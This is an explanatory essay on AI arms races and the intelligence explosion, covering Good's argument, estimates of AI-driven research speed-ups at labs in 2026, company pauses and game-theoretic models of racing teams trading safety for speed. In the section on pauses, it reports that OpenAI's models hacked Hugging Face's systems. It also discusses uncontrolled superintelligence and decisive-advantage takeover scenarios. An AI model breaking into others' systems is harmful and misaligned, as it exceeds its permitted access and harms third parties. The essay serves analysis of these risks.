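# Arms races and the intelligence explosion: what follows if one side arrives first, or if rivals arrive together

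## What is the claim about arms races and an intelligence explosion?

An AI arms race is a competition in which states or companies hurry to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because each fears that another will get there first. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that begins when AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement speeds up the next. Many writers call it "the singularity". Since the 1990s, some philosophers, computer scientists and strategists have argued that rivalry pushes people towards an intelligence explosion they might otherwise put off, and that the order in which rivals reach it could determine who holds power afterwards.

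Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including AI research. Superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion could start before either exists, with a system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at most other things. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies may well automate AI research before most other jobs. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and the companies have more data on it than anyone else.

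### Good's argument

The basic reasoning comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who set it out in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With the missing steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
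3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human can.
4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, then it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine is in the same position as its designer was, and the process repeats.

Good stated the first three steps and then went straight to the explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers added step 4 in *The Singularity* (2010), and Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the repetition in step 5 is only implicit in Good's paper. Good opens that paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He favoured hurrying for this reason, not because of any rival. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often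 omit.

The argument depends most on step 5, which assumes that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If a 10% improvement instead led to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, each generation would be better than the last, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, but the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and other defenders of the hypothesis have not given enough support for the growth they assume.

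Once AI does all the research, better AI means a larger and faster research workforce, but new ideas also get harder to find. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, keeps a constant pace at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If those values lasted and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than it is now about a year and a half after full automation. However, the estimates rest on thin historical data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

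Good's argument also contains no timetable, and a race depends on one. In the most extreme version, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, human-level AI takes two years to double its own speed, then one year, then six months. The intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would happen in that time, which is physically impossible. Ord adds that growth of this kind requires the time for each round of self-improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero, and a large training run can currently take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much time this can save.

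The argument about races requires progress fast enough that a rival a few months behind is far behind in capability, but that progress need not be infinite. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion in roughly this sense, as AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months or less.

By that definition, an intelligence explosion has not started. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading figures in the industry believed their technology had arrived at the singularity. A month later, Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, wrote that the productivity gains from automating AI research were not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. Their paper is the better guide because it describes the conditions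 for crossing that threshold.

### Which race?

People use "AI arms race" for at least three kinds of competition. States, above all the United States and China, compete for AGI and superintelligence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, centres on those two countries. Companies compete for the same systems, mostly for commercial reasons. Armed forces compete to put AI into drones and other weapons.

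Shulman and Armstrong gave the claim about arms races and an intelligence explosion its best-known early form in 2011. They worried about a sudden acceleration in the development of every kind of capability, including weapons. AI weapons themselves were not their main concern, and they noted that a country slightly behind in drones can still defend itself or deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

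Rivalry between states and rivalry between companies are harder to separate. A reader of Shulman and Armstrong's abstract asked in the comments whether a corporate race deserved attention too. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, predicted that governments would eventually take over, and cited the view of Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, that a government that got serious would probably have more resources than any private company. So far, though, companies are the ones automating AI research, and according to Chan and colleagues their total investment is a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Both kinds of competitor therefore matter, but they have different things at stake. A company that comes second may lose its market, while a state may fear for its independence and has an army it could use.

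### Why a race might override caution

The claim is that competition would keep people from choosing to avoid an intelligence explosion, even if it looked dangerous. This standard argument goes back to Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay that the mathematician and novelist wrote for a NASA symposium. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected progress to continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was terrified of it. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous designs.

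This is a good argument against a ban that binds only one country or that others can secretly break, but it is weaker against a ban that all the rivals want and can verify. Vinge assumed that no such ban could hold.

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) summarised a debate that was already familiar by then. Several authors wanted regulation to slow AI development. Believers in the singularity replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, and some pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how far that comparison holds when the thing to be controlled is software.

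A year later, Chalmers used the word "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People may not want to build the next system, or may prevent others from building it by legal, financial or military means. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen.

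In a footnote, Chalmers recalls asking cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether the US government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. This was one conversation, not a survey, but it shows how readily a reason to stop can become a reason to go faster when there is a rival. Shulman and Armstrong built their reply to Chalmers on this point, arguing that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, so states could have reason to pursue even very dangerous research.

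### One side first, or rivals together

In a one-sided arrival, one state or company goes through an intelligence explosion before any rival starts one. In a simultaneous arrival, two or more go through it so close together that none can act decisively in between. Whether arrivals count as simultaneous depends on the speed of the explosion as well as the lag, which is the calendar time by which the follower trails. A three-month lag might hardly matter at today's pace of progress, but at ten times that pace the follower would be behind by as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

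If one side arrives first, it is supposed to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals permanently if it chooses. Shulman and Armstrong thought the leader might even be able to disarm nuclear powers safely. The Modern War Institute at West Point quotes a report that compares the sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but it also warns that the nuclear analogy may exaggerate how quickly the effects would arrive. Opinions differ about what the winner would do. Shulman and Armstrong mention permanent totalitarianism as one possible outcome. Another is that the leader enforces safety rules on everyone and then proceeds slowly.

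If rivals arrive together, nobody is supposed to be in that position. In the hopeful version, rivals with superintelligence would deter each other, as nuclear powers do. Under one proposal, informational MAD, each side could wreck the other's computers, data and communications even after being attacked. In the pessimistic version, two very capable rivals each fear that the other will strike first.

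Both outcomes assume that somebody controls the AI, so Good's condition about docility applies here too. If the first superintelligence does not do what its owner wants, the owner has not won anything, and a rival's superintelligence that also disobeyed its owner would not restore the balance of power.

### How mutually assured destruction works

The hopeful version borrows from mutually assured destruction (MAD), a standoff in which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other in retaliation. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that this standoff does not follow automatically once both sides have terrible weapons. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing the enemy's full first attack, and a large arsenal does not guarantee it.

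Wohlstetter cited a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He replied that even if the bombers were in very strong shelters at ten separate sites, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack. Survival is also only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force must be affordable and stable in peacetime, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have dispersed or sheltered. The attacker can study all six requirements and exploit the one that is hardest to meet.

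Mutual destruction also requires that neither side has an adequate defence. In the 1960s the American general Glenn Kent spent most of a year comparing ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack, including missile defences, air defences and fallout shelters. *Thinking About America's Defense* describes the study, which concluded that the Soviet Union could overcome any American investment in these measures by spending less on a larger attack. American policy then shifted from limiting damage to securing a second strike. If defence had cost less than the attack needed to overcome it, a rich country might have been able to buy enough to protect itself.

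To deter an attack by threatening retaliation, a country must also be able to tell who attacked it. This was rarely much of a problem with ballistic missiles, because a launch is visible and, for most of the Cold War, each superpower had only one enemy capable of a disarming attack.

Finally, both sides must foresee the destruction, because a retaliatory force deters only an enemy that knows about it and believes in it. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) describes deterrence as requiring both the capability to act and the enemy's understanding. It gives the example of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, announcing that American forces could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet target system.

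Even when all these conditions hold, the standoff may not last. Rivals can accept that they are vulnerable to each other and do no more than protect their ability to retaliate, or they can try to escape that vulnerability. Milne (2017) studies this choice among nuclear-armed states. Equality alone would not make two owners of superintelligence safe from each other, because if each could disarm the other by moving first, both would have a reason to hurry.

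### The chain of claims

The full argument is a chain of four claims. They rest on different kinds of evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

1. **Competition speeds things up.** Rivals reach an intelligence explosion sooner than they would without each other.
2. **Safety suffers.** Competitors cut precautions to save time, because the benefits go to the winner while, as an entry on the forum LessWrong puts the worry, the risks affect the entire world.
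3. **A small lead becomes decisive.** Once the explosion begins, a lag of months turns into a gap that the follower cannot close or survive, even with nuclear weapons.
4. **Parity either stabilises or does not.** If rivals arrive together, each may be able to retaliate after any attack, in which case they have something like MAD. Or the advantage may lie with whoever strikes first.

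## Does competition make an intelligence explosion come sooner?

The claim that competition makes an intelligence explosion come sooner is hard to test directly, because nobody can observe a world where only one organisation is building advanced AI. Even a company without competitors would want the profits from automating research. It is easier to check whether rivals lead people to spend more, automate research earlier or refuse to stop, and whether those choices bring an intelligence explosion closer.

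More spending on AI does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Companies can speed up AI progress by adding money, chips and staff, but progress of that kind slows when those inputs stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that would keep speeding up even if staff and training compute stopped growing, because better AI would be doing more of the research. The argument that competition brings an explosion sooner depends on something like this happening at some point.

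### How rivals could speed each other up

The simplest way competition could bring an intelligence explosion sooner is by increasing spending on computing power, since a company that fears a rival has a reason to buy chips early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives a rough estimate of how fast the number of AI researchers could grow. The supply of chips for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and better methods let each chip do about ten times as much work as the year before. If both trends last until AI can match human researchers, the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

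Spending has been rising fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Investors provide most of the money, so budgets depend more on what investors expect than on current revenue. A company that looks likely to lose would probably struggle to raise as much. But the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, long before today's contest for superintelligence began. Rivalry didn't start this trend, though it may explain why companies still pay for it now that each step costs so much more.

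A second route is to put AI to work on AI research early, even when the same chips could be serving paying customers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share was probably tiny, and OpenAI did not publish it. At Anthropic, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

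Companies can also use a new model internally before they release it. Rivalry makes this more attractive because competitors can use a released model in their own research, or copy some of its abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a new restriction on how outside developers can use Anthropic's model. The company says the restriction makes large-scale distillation harder.

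Anthropic seems to have gone further with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. A reader in the Hacker News discussion *System Card* quoted the company's safety documentation as saying that Anthropic had limited the model's usefulness for building frontier language models, and that users would not see when the limits applied. If Anthropic's own researchers work without those limits, they have a better research tool than the one the company sells. But competition also pushes companies to release models quickly to win customers and revenue, which lets everyone else use the new models for research too. It's unclear whether the first explosion would come sooner through secrecy, which helps the leader, or release, which helps the followers.

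State backing could add far more money and urgency. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the US government can achieve technical breakthroughs when it tries hard. He also noted that government attention could slow development, because a government that took the danger seriously might impose a moratorium on private developers.

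In September 2026 President Trump rejected new rules for AI and dismissed fears about it as "a hoax", Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Declining to slow companies down helps them go faster, but much less than a national crash programme would.

### How rivals could slow each other down

Rivals also keep secrets from each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they would not share what they learned about making AI more capable either, so secrecy would slow progress as well as reduce safety. He could not say which effect was larger.

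Secrecy leads to duplicated work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and similar estimates exist for Chinese companies. If each company hides its failed experiments, others will waste compute repeating some of them.

Dividing the world's chips among several companies may also limit the largest projects, because some algorithmic improvements help only at very large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little compute to use them. If five companies each held a fifth of the chips, none could train as large a model as a joint project could, and some good ideas would go unused. But competition probably also increases the total number of chips, and five companies will try more varied ideas than one.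 Duplication is therefore a reason to doubt that rivalry speeds up progress as much as spending suggests, but it is weak evidence that rivalry slows it overall.

Export controls are a deliberate way to slow a rival. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was chip bans, not money. This suggests the controls slow Chinese companies. But they don't necessarily delay the *first* intelligence explosion, because the leading American companies keep their chips and face less competition for new ones. The controls may therefore lengthen the lag between leader and follower, which makes it more likely that one side arrives first than that both arrive together.

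Sabotage could also delay the leader by damaging its data centres or corrupting its models. Even the threat of sabotage might slow a project, since its owner would have to spend time and money on security and might have to work in isolation.

Finally, a race can provoke opposition at home. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *Economist* figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, warns that a backlash against disruption from AI could lead to broad bans on new data centres. If computing power is the main bottleneck, such bans could affect the timing of an intelligence explosion more than anything rivals do to each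 other.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic publishes the most detailed measure of how much AI research is now done by AI. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads": it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates on large parts of the task, and none was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a slightly different starting point of 1% in March.

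*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the AL ratings. Using a separate model is better than having one model grade its own work, but both are versions of Claude and could make the same mistakes. Anthropic also chose the records and the method, so it would help a great deal if an outside group repeated the work.

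Even if the 26% is exactly right, it measures who does the work, not how much faster the work gets done. Suppose those tasks used to take up 26% of everyone's time and now take none, while everything else takes as long as before. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise and check what AI produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much code.

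This helps make sense of a less dramatic finding that Anthropic published five days after the index. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanied the model, states that the company has not measured any lasting doubling of its research pace that it could credit to AI, and that the model remains far from substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. But AI could still be making research 1.5 times as fast without producing a doubling.

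METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI research at Anthropic had sped up dramatically while the company was developing Opus 5.5, or would once staff could use the model. Anthropic reports that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion. METR was not paid, but its evaluation was preliminary. It tested the model on five tasks over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

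Cunningham and colleagues ask how large a speed-up would be enough. They multiply three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, so they set this at 1.
2. **The gain in research effort from more capable AI.** This is the unknown, and they solve for it.
3. **The gain in capability from better algorithms.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Their value for this quantity is 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the score.

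Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the second quantity must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Seven such gains compound to nearly three times as much research, which is about enough to triple algorithmic efficiency again. The cycle can then repeat without extra staff or chips.

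To estimate how close companies are to self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If they had gained nothing from AI at the start, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. They would have needed to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The researchers conclude that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain itself but has been growing stronger, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

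This result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold. Using that estimate, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the paper's figure of 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster since 2024 than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers matter, and companies have not published most of them.

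It also doesn't contradict the estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite. Those describe what might happen after AI has taken over all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is enough.

Sudden jumps in AI capability will not settle this question, because they may come from human research. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* examines an apparent leap by Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. It quotes the company attributing the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who said AI had not significantly helped with those advances.

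*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) provides a model of how this can happen. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that more than make up for the growing difficulty of research. In this model, progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Neither a smooth trend nor a sudden leap therefore reliably shows whether the explosion has begun.

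This evidence supports the modest claim that racing brings forward the date at which the feedback might become strong enough for an intelligence explosion, because companies are adding money and chips and automating research as fast as they can. Nobody has yet shown that the feedback is that strong.

### Would a company stop if its rivals did not?

If the feedback does become strong enough, companies could still decide to stop. The race argument's clearest prediction is that each company would refuse to pause alone, for the same reason that people at West Point gave Chalmers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic makes a version of this argument. It says a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, so it wants a mechanism that would let several laboratories slow down together.

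Anthropic had presented itself as unusually cautious and had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed that policy. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a rare explicit example of rivalry making a developer less willing to pause.

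Two companies then paused training despite the competition. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI stopped some of its training after discovering that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training that summer. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved a release planned for October because of safety concerns. Neither company waited for all its rivals to pause, which suggests that competition does not always override caution.

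A fairly good explanation is that the companies were responding to failures in their own systems, and a model that breaks into other people's computers creates legal and commercial trouble for its maker whatever rivals are doing. When a project is going well, it is much harder to stop it for fear that its success might be dangerous, and the race argument is mainly about that case. The events of 2026 are good evidence that companies will accept some delay after a visible accident, but they provide little evidence about whether a company would give up a year while others continued.

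Anthropic's conduct in September fits the same pattern. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace across the industry, and the company released Opus 5.5 ten days later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as "the new leading model" and as the company's first release since that call. Outside evaluators had tested the model, and Amodei's argument did not require Anthropic to slow down alone. Still, under the race argument, a worried company would be expected to ask everyone to slow down while it keeps releasing better models.

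### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Amodei wants AI to develop at a pace that lets safety practices stay ahead of its abilities while keeping the United States competitive with China, according to Help Net Security. How slow that pace can be depends on what China is trying to do.

Racing to build AGI has some official support in the United States. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

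Chinese policy looks different. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, concentrates on getting people and businesses to use AI. It aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A government mainly interested in reaching superintelligence first would have little reason to make adoption its headline measure. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and that Americans who insist it is could help to create such a race.

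The case on the other side comes mostly from Chinese companies. Liang has named AGI as DeepSeek's goal. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step toward artificial superintelligence. Both men had reasons to impress investors and recruits, but so do the heads of American companies, whose ambitions people generally take as evidence of a race. Public plans also can't rule out a secret state project, although a large one would need many advanced chips, which Chinese companies find hard to get.

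There is good evidence that some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese state has made it a priority. The state could change its mind quickly, particularly if it came to believe the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

A separate objection is that "arms race" is the wrong name even if both countries are competing hard. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense, and that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses. Companies buy most of the chips to sell services, and one country can benefit from medicines that another country's AI discovers, but not from that country's missiles. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it does little to weaken the claim that competition makes an intelligence explosion come sooner,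 which requires only that rivalry makes each side hurry.

One side can even race alone. If American companies and officials believe that China is racing, they will hurry whether or not they are right. But if they are wrong, the United States would lose less by slowing down than they think, and the agreement it most needs would be one among American companies.

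## How much safety do competitors give up for speed?

Hurrying is most dangerous when competitors skip precautions to save time. Economists and political scientists study how far competitors might go by using mathematical models in which each one trades safety for speed. These models help researchers work out which features of a race lead competitors to take larger risks. Researchers can't use them to estimate the real chance of a disaster, because nobody knows what numbers to put in.

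Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race works like this:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions always slow a team down.
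- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. At µ = 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping every precaution while the strongest keeps all of its own. At µ = 5, the weakest team would still be far behind after doing the same.

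### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest version, teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what money and staff they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. With nothing to tell them apart, all the teams choose the same *s*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

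1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Each extra win is worth *es*. Winning is worth *s* on average, because the AI works with probability *s*, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. The expected gain is therefore *es*ε/µ.
4. The team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely to end in disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

When the gain equals the loss, no team can do better by changing only its own choice, so the teams are in equilibrium. This happens when *es*/µ = 1/*n*, or *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

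When two teams have full enmity and µ = 1, each chooses *s* = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If their enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. With five teams and full enmity, the risk is 80%.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

With private information, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not the other teams'. Its equilibrium safety is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weak teams take more risks than strong ones.

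With public information, every team knows every capability, and the leader's choice of safety depends on its advantage over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it by taking less care.

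Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster:

- **Private information:** 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if µ is less than *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.
- **Public information:** 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ is less than *e*. Otherwise, add (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) to that figure.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | µ | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
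|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting precautions, because it would rarely win with them. Strong teams can take more care, but this uses up some of their advantage and leaves the teams' scores closer together than their capabilities. A team can then overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, even the strongest possible team chooses *s* = 0.5, no more than a team that knows nothing, and all weaker teams choose less.

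With public information, the danger comes from close races. In the same example, the leader's safety equals its lead. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the average safety is one third and the risk is two thirds.

Public information is safer than private information when enmity (*e*) is lower and µ is small. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, a leader that knows it is at least 0.5 ahead can take every precaution. With two teams, a quarter of races have a lead that large. A leader with only private information doesn't know it is that far ahead. Even as enmity approaches zero, the private-information formula still gives a risk of 33%, because a team that took more care could lose to a less careful one.

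At µ = 5 the order reverses, and disaster becomes more likely with public information than with private. With private information, a disaster requires every team to be weak, since otherwise a strong and careful team wins. With public information, it only requires the top two teams to be close in capability, which happens more often.

### When extra rivals lower the risk

Adding teams never makes the race safer when teams have no information or public information. With private information, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At µ = 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

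This is a poor argument for encouraging more AI companies, because it works only if capability matters much more than risk-taking and rivals can't see how capable the others are. Leading companies publish test scores and sell their models, so their situation is probably closer to public information, though they can hide their newest systems for a while. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, three more teams raise the risk with public information from 10% to 22%, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

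Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They point out that secrecy could help in some races but would also make trust harder to build.

### How much does a small lead matter?

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Real research also depends on luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the trade-off between capability and safety for two states but lets the state that is behind win sometimes. If one state's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race.

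At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of the original model.

More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because giving up a precaution raises a state's chance of victory by more in these races. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information, and public information is riskier than private information only in very decisive races. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes the riskier of the two at a decisiveness of about *m* = 6.

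When two states know they are almost equal in capability, and a tiny advantage guarantees victory, both will cut precautions to gain that advantage. As victory comes to depend more on luck, cutting precautions helps them less, so both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond less strongly to the growing role of luck.

This weakens the argument for secrecy. A new method can still turn a follower into a leader, which suggests that AI development isn't perfectly decisive, but nobody has a good way to measure *m* for AI.

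Emery-Xu and colleagues look for the same forces in history. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States spent heavily to build one. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though some physicists still worried, despite reassuring calculations, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the idea that states take more risks when the prospects are clearer, but the war had also become far more intense by then, which could explain much of the change.

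The space-race and missile examples are weaker evidence about safety. They show that beliefs about a rival affect how fast a country moves, but little about whether it takes fewer precautions. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States realised it had a close rival and sped up its own programme. The US Air Force also believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four.

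Information can also reduce dangers other than accidents. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and assume the worst. She would prefer fast progress that others can observe. She worries that states could misread each other and go to war. She and Armstrong and colleagues could both be right, since more openness could make war less likely but an accident more likely.

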